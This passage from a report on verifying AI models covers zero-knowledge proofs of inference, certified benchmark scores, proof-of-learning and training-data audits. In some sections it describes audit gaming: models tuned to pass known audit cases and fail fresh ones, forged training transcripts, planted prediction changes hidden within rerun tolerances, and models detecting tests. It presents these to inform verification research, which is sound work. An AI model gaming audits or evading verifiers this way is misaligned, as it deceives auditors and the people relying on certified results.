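Nearly all of the 110 tokens a second in FlashProve's speed figure are tokens the model reads, because by default each proof covers only the model's choice of one token after a text of 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and if someone cuts off the end of a reply, the rest still passes as a shorter reply. Sable's proof covers every token the model writes, how it sampled them and where it stopped.

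FlashProve also needs batches to reach this speed. *Maverick* (2026), a paper about a different method, reports 58.8 seconds for a single request.

#### Proving 1,000 benchmark answers

One-token proofs are enough for a multiple-choice test. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each with a prompt of 1,024 tokens. On one H100, FlashProve would need

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 1{,}024}{110} \approx 9{,}300 \text{ seconds}$$

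or about two hours and 35 minutes. Ordinary inference would take roughly two minutes of GPU time. The developer would also spend 39 minutes committing to the weights, but according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The proofs would take up 19 gigabytes. Checking them one after another on a single processor thread would take almost six hours, but a machine with 24 threads could probably do it in about 15 minutes.

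Longer answers take more time and money to prove. If each question and answer together came to 4,096 tokens, Sable would take about 26 hours to prove 1,000 answers on one GPU, compared with 31–38 minutes for ordinary inference. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents per proof, or $64 in total. At 16,384 tokens each, which is quite possible for a model that reasons at length, the proofs would take 4.6 days. Proofs for larger models would also take longer. DeepSeek-V4 uses about three times as many weights per token as Llama 4 Maverick, so its proofs would presumably take about three times as long.

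This overhead is practical for an important benchmark, but not for every answer a company sells. A company could instead prove a random sample of its answers, chosen after it had sent them. Proving one in 100 with FlashProve would add 72–94% to the GPU time. That is still a lot more than an enclave adds, but the overhead may keep falling. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarizes a talk on how researchers have narrowed the gap between proving and inference over the past two years, and describes real-time proofs for leading models as increasingly plausible.

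### What a certified score leaves open

A valid proof of a high test score doesn't show that the model does well on other questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. An auditor wants to know that the model is accurate, but the company would rather deny claims to save money. The company proves that the model's error rate on the audit cases is at most some limit $t$. The public assumes that this limit also holds for new claims, but the proof covers only the audit cases.

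An honest company's model might do somewhat worse on new cases than on the audit cases, but a dishonest company that knows the audit cases in advance can make the gap much larger. Luck and colleagues demonstrated this with cryptography that worked correctly each time. Some of their models scored above 99% on the audit data and below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Others treated two groups almost equally in the audit and almost as unequally as possible afterwards.

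Common statistical comparisons of the training and audit data didn't reveal the trick. A proof that the company had trained the model correctly wouldn't have helped either, because the company chose the training data. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, but the trick also worked in preliminary tests on neural networks. Developers of language models could use a similar trick whenever a benchmark is public.

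Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable to the attack, and three more would be if auditors used public data, as the papers describing those schemes suggest. The other three resisted the attack, but they guarantee results only for the audit data or customer queries they cover.

#### Choosing the questions after the commitment

The proposed fix is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh questions at random, so that the developer cannot prepare the model for those questions. The developer then proves the model's score on them.

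The auditor still has to allow for luck. Suppose the auditor passes any model whose measured error is at most $t + \delta$. With $n$ questions, the chance of passing a model whose true error is above $t + 2\delta$ is at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

If $t$ is 5%, $\delta$ is 2 percentage points and there are 10,000 questions, the auditor accepts a measured error of up to 7%. A model with a true error above 9% then has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. With only 1,000 questions, the same confidence requires a $\delta$ of about 6 points, so the auditor could only rule out true errors above about 17%. Ten thousand proofs with FlashProve would take about 26 hours on one GPU.

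The auditor also needs new questions for the next model, because the developer has seen the old ones. Getting them may be harder than paying for the proofs, since good test questions in specialised fields are expensive to write and there may not be 10,000 of them.

Fresh questions also don't help if customers use the model in ways the auditor didn't expect, or if the model detects that it is being tested.

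Like a published hash, the certificate covers only what the developer committed to, so Song's design has the developer commit to hidden prompts as well as weights. Luck and colleagues claim that auditors need a stronger guarantee than the earlier proof systems provide, not that those systems are technically wrong.

### Open-weight and closed models

Anyone with suitable hardware can rerun a public test on an open-weight model, so a proof mainly saves effort. One person can make a proof with Sable, and everyone else can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core without downloading the weights. The weights are already public, so there is no need to hide them, and readers can calculate the commitment from the published file to confirm that the proof is about the right model.

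Open weights also allow checks that use fewer computing resources. In *Maverick*, the customer's computer has a server calculate the large matrix products and checks the results itself. For Llama 4, the customer's computer stores 3.3 gigabytes of data instead of about 400 gigabytes of weights, and the server does no extra work. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a record of the calculation in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals a small part of it for checking. That part includes some of the weights, which is harmless if they are public.

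A zero-knowledge proof of an open-weight model's answer is more useful when the input is private. A patient could prove that a public diagnostic model gave a certain result on her medical records without revealing them. The weights would be part of the public statement, and her records would be the private witness. A commitment or a hospital's signature would still have to tie the proof to her real records.

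Outsiders can't rerun a closed model. If its developer won't share the weights with anyone and outsiders don't trust its servers, a zero-knowledge proof may be the only way to confirm which model answered. These proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions, not on trust in a hardware manufacturer, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with requirements to slow down AI development. For example, a regulator could check that a company's chips were running approved models.

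People still have to trust or inspect the software that checks the proofs. FlashProve's designers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's main guarantees. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast one on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same system, and nobody has formally verified the program that makes the proofs.

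A flaw in the verifier could cause it to accept a false proof, and a flaw in the program that generates the proofs could leak information about the weights. The risk of a leak is a good reason to test that program first on a model whose weights are already public, such as Llama 4 Maverick.

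## Checking claims about training data and training runs

A zero-knowledge proof can show which weights produced an answer, but not where the weights came from. Developers make claims about the data they used, as in the summaries that EU law requires, and the data they left out, such as the hazardous biology data that OpenAI says it filtered from gpt-oss's training data. They may also claim that training a model took less computation than a legal threshold. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adds claims about the settings of the run, such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning. Customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model also want to know that the company carried out the agreed steps and no others.

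Testing a finished model rarely settles claims about how it was trained. Two ten-billion-weight models have files of the same size, even if one trained on ten times as much text and so took ten times as much computation. A model that can summarize the plot of a novel may have learned it from the novel or from reviews.

Tampering can be just as hard to see. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) altered some of the training steps of a four-billion-parameter language model to change ten chosen predictions. All ten changed, but the model's overall accuracy moved by only 0.024 percentage points.

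### Training transcripts

A verifier can learn much more from a training transcript, which records the training data in the order the model saw them, the code and settings, the random seeds, and intermediate checkpoints. The verifier could repeat the whole run and compare the final weights, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*.

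Repeating a training run and comparing the final weights wouldn't work as a check, because tiny rounding differences between runs accumulate. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, retrained a small image classifier from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. The two sets of final weights differed by about 95% of the distance between independently trained models. After a single step, they differed by only about 0.1% of that distance.

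Verifiers therefore rerun short segments. Suppose the transcript has checkpoint $W_{i-1}$ at the start of a segment and $W_i$ at the end. The verifier loads $W_{i-1}$, trains on the listed data and gets $\hat{W}_i$. One way to measure the error is

$$e_i = \frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert}$$

which compares the mismatch with the distance the weights moved. An honest segment gives a value near zero. If the developer skipped the segment and saved the same checkpoint twice, the error is 1.

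#### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues designed their method partly to settle disputes over who trained a model. The developer saves a checkpoint every $k$ steps, along with the training settings, a list of the data used in each step, and hashes of those data. The developer then encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date, so a thief can't copy the record and claim to have been first. One checkpoint per pass through the data was enough in their tests, and many developers already save them that often.

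The verifier first checks that the starting weights look random. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. For each pass through the data, the verifier then reruns the few training segments in which the weights changed most. Someone who stole the final weights would have to fake a training record that leads from random weights to the stolen ones, and any sudden jump in that record would be among the largest changes, which are the ones the verifier reruns.

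Researchers soon found ways to fool these checks. According to Choi and colleagues, a forger can pick starting weights that pass as random but are close to the target, or construct training examples that push the weights in any chosen direction. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note in *SciCheck* that some forgeries require fewer resources than honest training.

Proof-of-learning also assumes that the forger wants to save computing power. A developer that wants to hide its training data has already completed the real run, and may be willing to use far more computing power to create a convincing false record.

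#### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues set out to catch that developer. Their method takes away its freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. Both come from a seed

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, H(d_n) \,\|\, r\big)$$

where $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the training documents, $H$ is a hash function and $r$ is a short random number. If the developer later swaps one document for a more innocent one, the seed changes, and with it the starting weights and the whole order. The saved checkpoints then no longer fit the record.

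The verifier also needs a cheap way to check every segment, since it can afford to rerun only a few. Choi and colleagues found that a model briefly memorizes what it has just read. They measure this for a document $d$ and checkpoint $W$ as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d$$

where the loss is higher the more the text surprises the model. If the loss is 3.3 on unseen text and 3.1 on the document, $M$ is 0.2. On average, $M$ peaks at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on a document and then slowly falls. A verifier can test a small sample of each segment's documents and see whether the peaks come where the transcript puts them.

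The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens. Choi and colleagues forged its transcript in several ways.

| False record | Cheap tests on every segment | Rerunning a segment |
|---|---|---|
| Joins two separate runs | Weights jump, and memorization of earlier data stops abruptly | Confirms the forgery |
| Fills a gap with invented checkpoints | No memorization of the listed data | Confirms the forgery |
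| Omits a large amount of extra data | Memorization looks normal, but weights move unusually far | Confirms the forgery |
| Lists data the model never saw | Too little memorization of the listed data | Confirms the forgery |
| Omits a little extra data in a few segments | Nothing unusual | Helps only if the verifier picks one of those segments |

The new tests cost 1.3% as much computation as the training run if the verifier samples 1% of the data. Reruns cost extra.

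The last row matters most to a novelist, because one book is a tiny part of a training set. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of that data during training, so nobody can fix its order in advance. This is a large gap, since many current models go through long runs of reinforcement learning.

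### How many segments to check

If a share $s$ of the segments is false and the verifier picks $k$ at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is about

$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

If 5% of the segments are false, 60 random checks have a probability of $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%, of finding at least one. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the run, so longer runs need proportionally less checking. But if only one segment in 1,000 is false, 60 checks find it about 6% of the time, so a developer that needs only one segment to plant a backdoor would probably go undetected.

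The developer must also commit to the whole transcript before the verifier picks which parts to check. If the developer learns the choices one by one during training, it can cheat freely after the last one.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on small models with at most 500,000 parameters. When 10% of a run was invented and they checked ten segments, the formula predicted that up to 35% of the forgeries would pass. In the tests, 31% to 49% passed, depending on the kind of model. Nearly all the excess was due to chance in which segments were picked. One forgery, however, passed even though the verifier had picked the segment in which the real training stopped. Because 35 of that segment's 50 steps were genuine, its error of 0.58 was within the tolerance of 0.65.

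The 95% figure therefore assumes that a rerun always detects a false segment. If it does so only half the time, the probability that 60 checks detect at least one false segment is $1 - 0.975^{60}$, or about 78%.

Long segments between checkpoints make reruns less reliable. A developer that saves fewer checkpoints needs less storage, but more rounding error builds up between them, so the verifier has to tolerate larger differences. An attacker can hide changes within that tolerance. Su and colleagues tested this against a version of proof-of-learning by trying to change 100 of Qwen3-4B's predictions. They changed none when the verifier reran single steps, but all 100 when it reran segments of 2,000 steps.

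Su and colleagues' own method, OVIG, compares gradients instead of weights. It measures how the differences are spread across many individual numbers, so a large change to a few of them can't disappear in an overall average. None of the attacks they tested succeeded, even with 2,000-step segments, but they designed both the defence and the attacks, and they left out attacks on the optimiser's stored values. OVIG is also meant for outsourced fine-tuning, in which the customer fixes the data and settings beforehand. An outsider can't use it to check whether a developer has listed all the data it chose for itself.

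### Claims about computing power

A valid transcript shows that a developer did at least a certain amount of computation, but a developer that wants to stay below a legal threshold would report too little, perhaps by leaving out a whole run.

Shavit proposes using the chips to detect hidden training runs. Each chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and for every snapshot the developer would have to produce a training transcript that leads to those weights. A snapshot without a transcript would point to a hidden run. Governments would also have to track chip sales, or a developer could train on chips the inspectors didn't know about. Shavit acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features.

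Counting chips also makes transcripts harder to forge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a verifier who knows how much computing power a developer has can put an upper limit on how much was available for making a false record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that partial reruns could be ready in one to five years. It describes doing them in a data centre that both sides trust, because the verifier would otherwise see the developer's data and weights.

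### Proofs that hide the data and weights

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAUDIT, a system for verifying training without a trusted data centre. The developer publishes a commitment to every item in its training set, and public random numbers determine the order of training. The developer then makes a zero-knowledge proof for each training step and publishes a commitment to the final weights. Anyone can check that the committed weights came from the committed data without seeing either, though the model's architecture is public.

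Outsiders can then ask questions about the data or the weights. The developer calculates the answer and proves that it used the same committed files. For example, it can prove to a photographer that no training image closely resembles her picture, as measured by an agreed program. This check cost $108 for a set of 1,020 flower photographs. Checking whether a film recommender had pushed a particular film down its rankings cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision.

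Proving the training itself cost an estimated $282 or more for results within one percentage point of those from ordinary training. But the models were small image classifiers and recommenders, and proving one training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds.

These proofs take too much computation to use on large language models for now. Kaizen, another system that proves every step, takes 882 seconds per step for an image model with ten million parameters. At that speed, the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues studied would take about six months to prove, and GPT-2's steps would take longer because they are much larger. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) suggests starting with fine-tuning methods that train a small add-on and leave the model's original weights unchanged.

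*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this computation by instead proving how well the finished model predicts texts chosen by the auditor. The auditor chooses the texts only after the developer has committed to the model's weights. The auditor can use the proof to check, for example, a claim that training made the model good at medicine.

| | ZKAUDIT | Kaizen | zkLLMPoT |
|---|---|---|---|
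| What the proof covers | Every training step | Every training step | One test of the finished weights |
| Model size | 3.5 million parameters | 10.1 million | Up to 13 billion |
| Time to make a proof | Up to 328 s per image per step | 882 s per step | 131 s for 512 tokens |

The last column isn't fairly comparable with the others, although Liang and colleagues present it that way. They also calculated their times by adding up separate measurements of each kind of operation, mostly using made-up numbers as inputs, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer.

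A zkLLMPoT proof is in effect a certified test score, despite the "proof of training" in its name. It doesn't show which data the developer used, how many training steps it ran or whether it trained the model at all, so a company that had stolen the weights could produce the same proof.

### Membership tests on open-weight models

People who have only a model's weights can try a membership test, which estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest version calculates the model's loss on the text. An unusually low loss suggests that the text was part of that data.

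It is hard to decide when a model's loss on a text is unusually low. A model predicts a legal disclaimer well whether or not it trained on that exact copy, and it may predict a strange poem poorly even after training on it. Testers therefore compare the model's loss on a text with another model's loss on the same text, or with the model's own loss on similar texts. In 2024, Duan and colleagues tried several such methods on the Pythia models, whose training data are public, so they could check the results. Most of the methods did little better than guessing.

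Choi and colleagues' results help explain why. The researchers could detect memorization because they had checkpoints from before and after the model was trained on each document. An outsider with only the final weights has no earlier checkpoint to compare them with, and by the end of training, memorization of most documents has faded. Large models are also trained on many documents only once or a few times among trillions of tokens.

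A novelist has a better chance of detecting whether a model was trained on her book if she tests every page and combines the results. For comparison, she needs similar pages that she is sure the developer never had, such as unpublished drafts. Newer books by other people are unsuitable because a difference in loss may only reflect their more recent language. If the model reproduces whole pages of a distinctive book word for word, that is far better evidence than any of these scores, though the training data could have included those pages only as quotations in other sources.

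Customers of a closed model often can't see the probabilities that the test requires. With zkLLMPoT, a developer could prove its model's loss on the novelist's text without showing her the weights. She could then rely on the loss figure, but would still have to interpret it.

A developer accused of training on a text can also respond with a training transcript that doesn't contain it. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines this use of proof-of-learning. Such a transcript may be false. Choi and colleagues cite researchers who forged records for small networks to support untrue claims about the networks' training data, and say that their own rule for fixing the order of the data would prevent this.

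### Searching the data of fully open models

For a fully open release, the novelist can search the training data. The non-profit Ai2 releases its OLMo language models with their training data and offers a search tool called OLMoTrace. The tool finds long stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the user the documents that contain them. This takes seconds, even with trillions of tokens.

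The search is fast because Ai2 has built an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the index, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Since $2^{40}$ is about 1.1 trillion, around 40 steps are enough to find a phrase in a trillion tokens.

A match shows that the text was in the data, but not that the model got its answer from that document. OLMoTrace misses paraphrases and translations because it matches only exact wording. If a search of the complete data for several distinctive sentences from a book finds nothing, the developer probably didn't include an ordinary copy of the book. Membership tests that use only the weights can't rule out a book this clearly.

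The search still depends on the developer publishing the data it really used, and the developer of one Pythia model apparently didn't. Because fully open developers also publish checkpoints, outsiders can check whether the published data is the real data without asking permission. Choi and colleagues ran their memorization test on three Pythia models using only public files, and found peaks in memorization at the points expected from the published data order. Anyone with enough hardware can also rerun segments of the training.

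### Runs and data outside the record

All these methods check a record that the developer has supplied, and the record can be accurate but incomplete. In SciCheck as described, a developer could even submit genuine segments from one run and the finished model from another. Nguyen and colleagues note that this is easy to fix by checking that each segment starts with the weights that ended the previous one, and that the last segment ends with the submitted model.

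A separate training run is harder to find. Suppose a company trains a model on pirated novels, uses it to generate millions of stories, and trains its public model on the stories. The transcript of the public model's training would be accurate, and a search of that model's training data would find only the stories. Jia and colleagues require a proof for any model that supplies the starting weights, but not for one that generated the training data. Shavit's chip snapshots might expose the run on the novels if it took place on monitored chips.

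Developers can also change the data before they commit to them. Comparing hashes wouldn't reveal a lightly edited copy of a book. ZKAUDIT's similarity check would be harder to evade, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues warn that the system doesn't protect against data manipulated beforehand. To find such changes, a verifier would need the original files, the code that processed them, and some reason to believe the developer had handed over all the originals.
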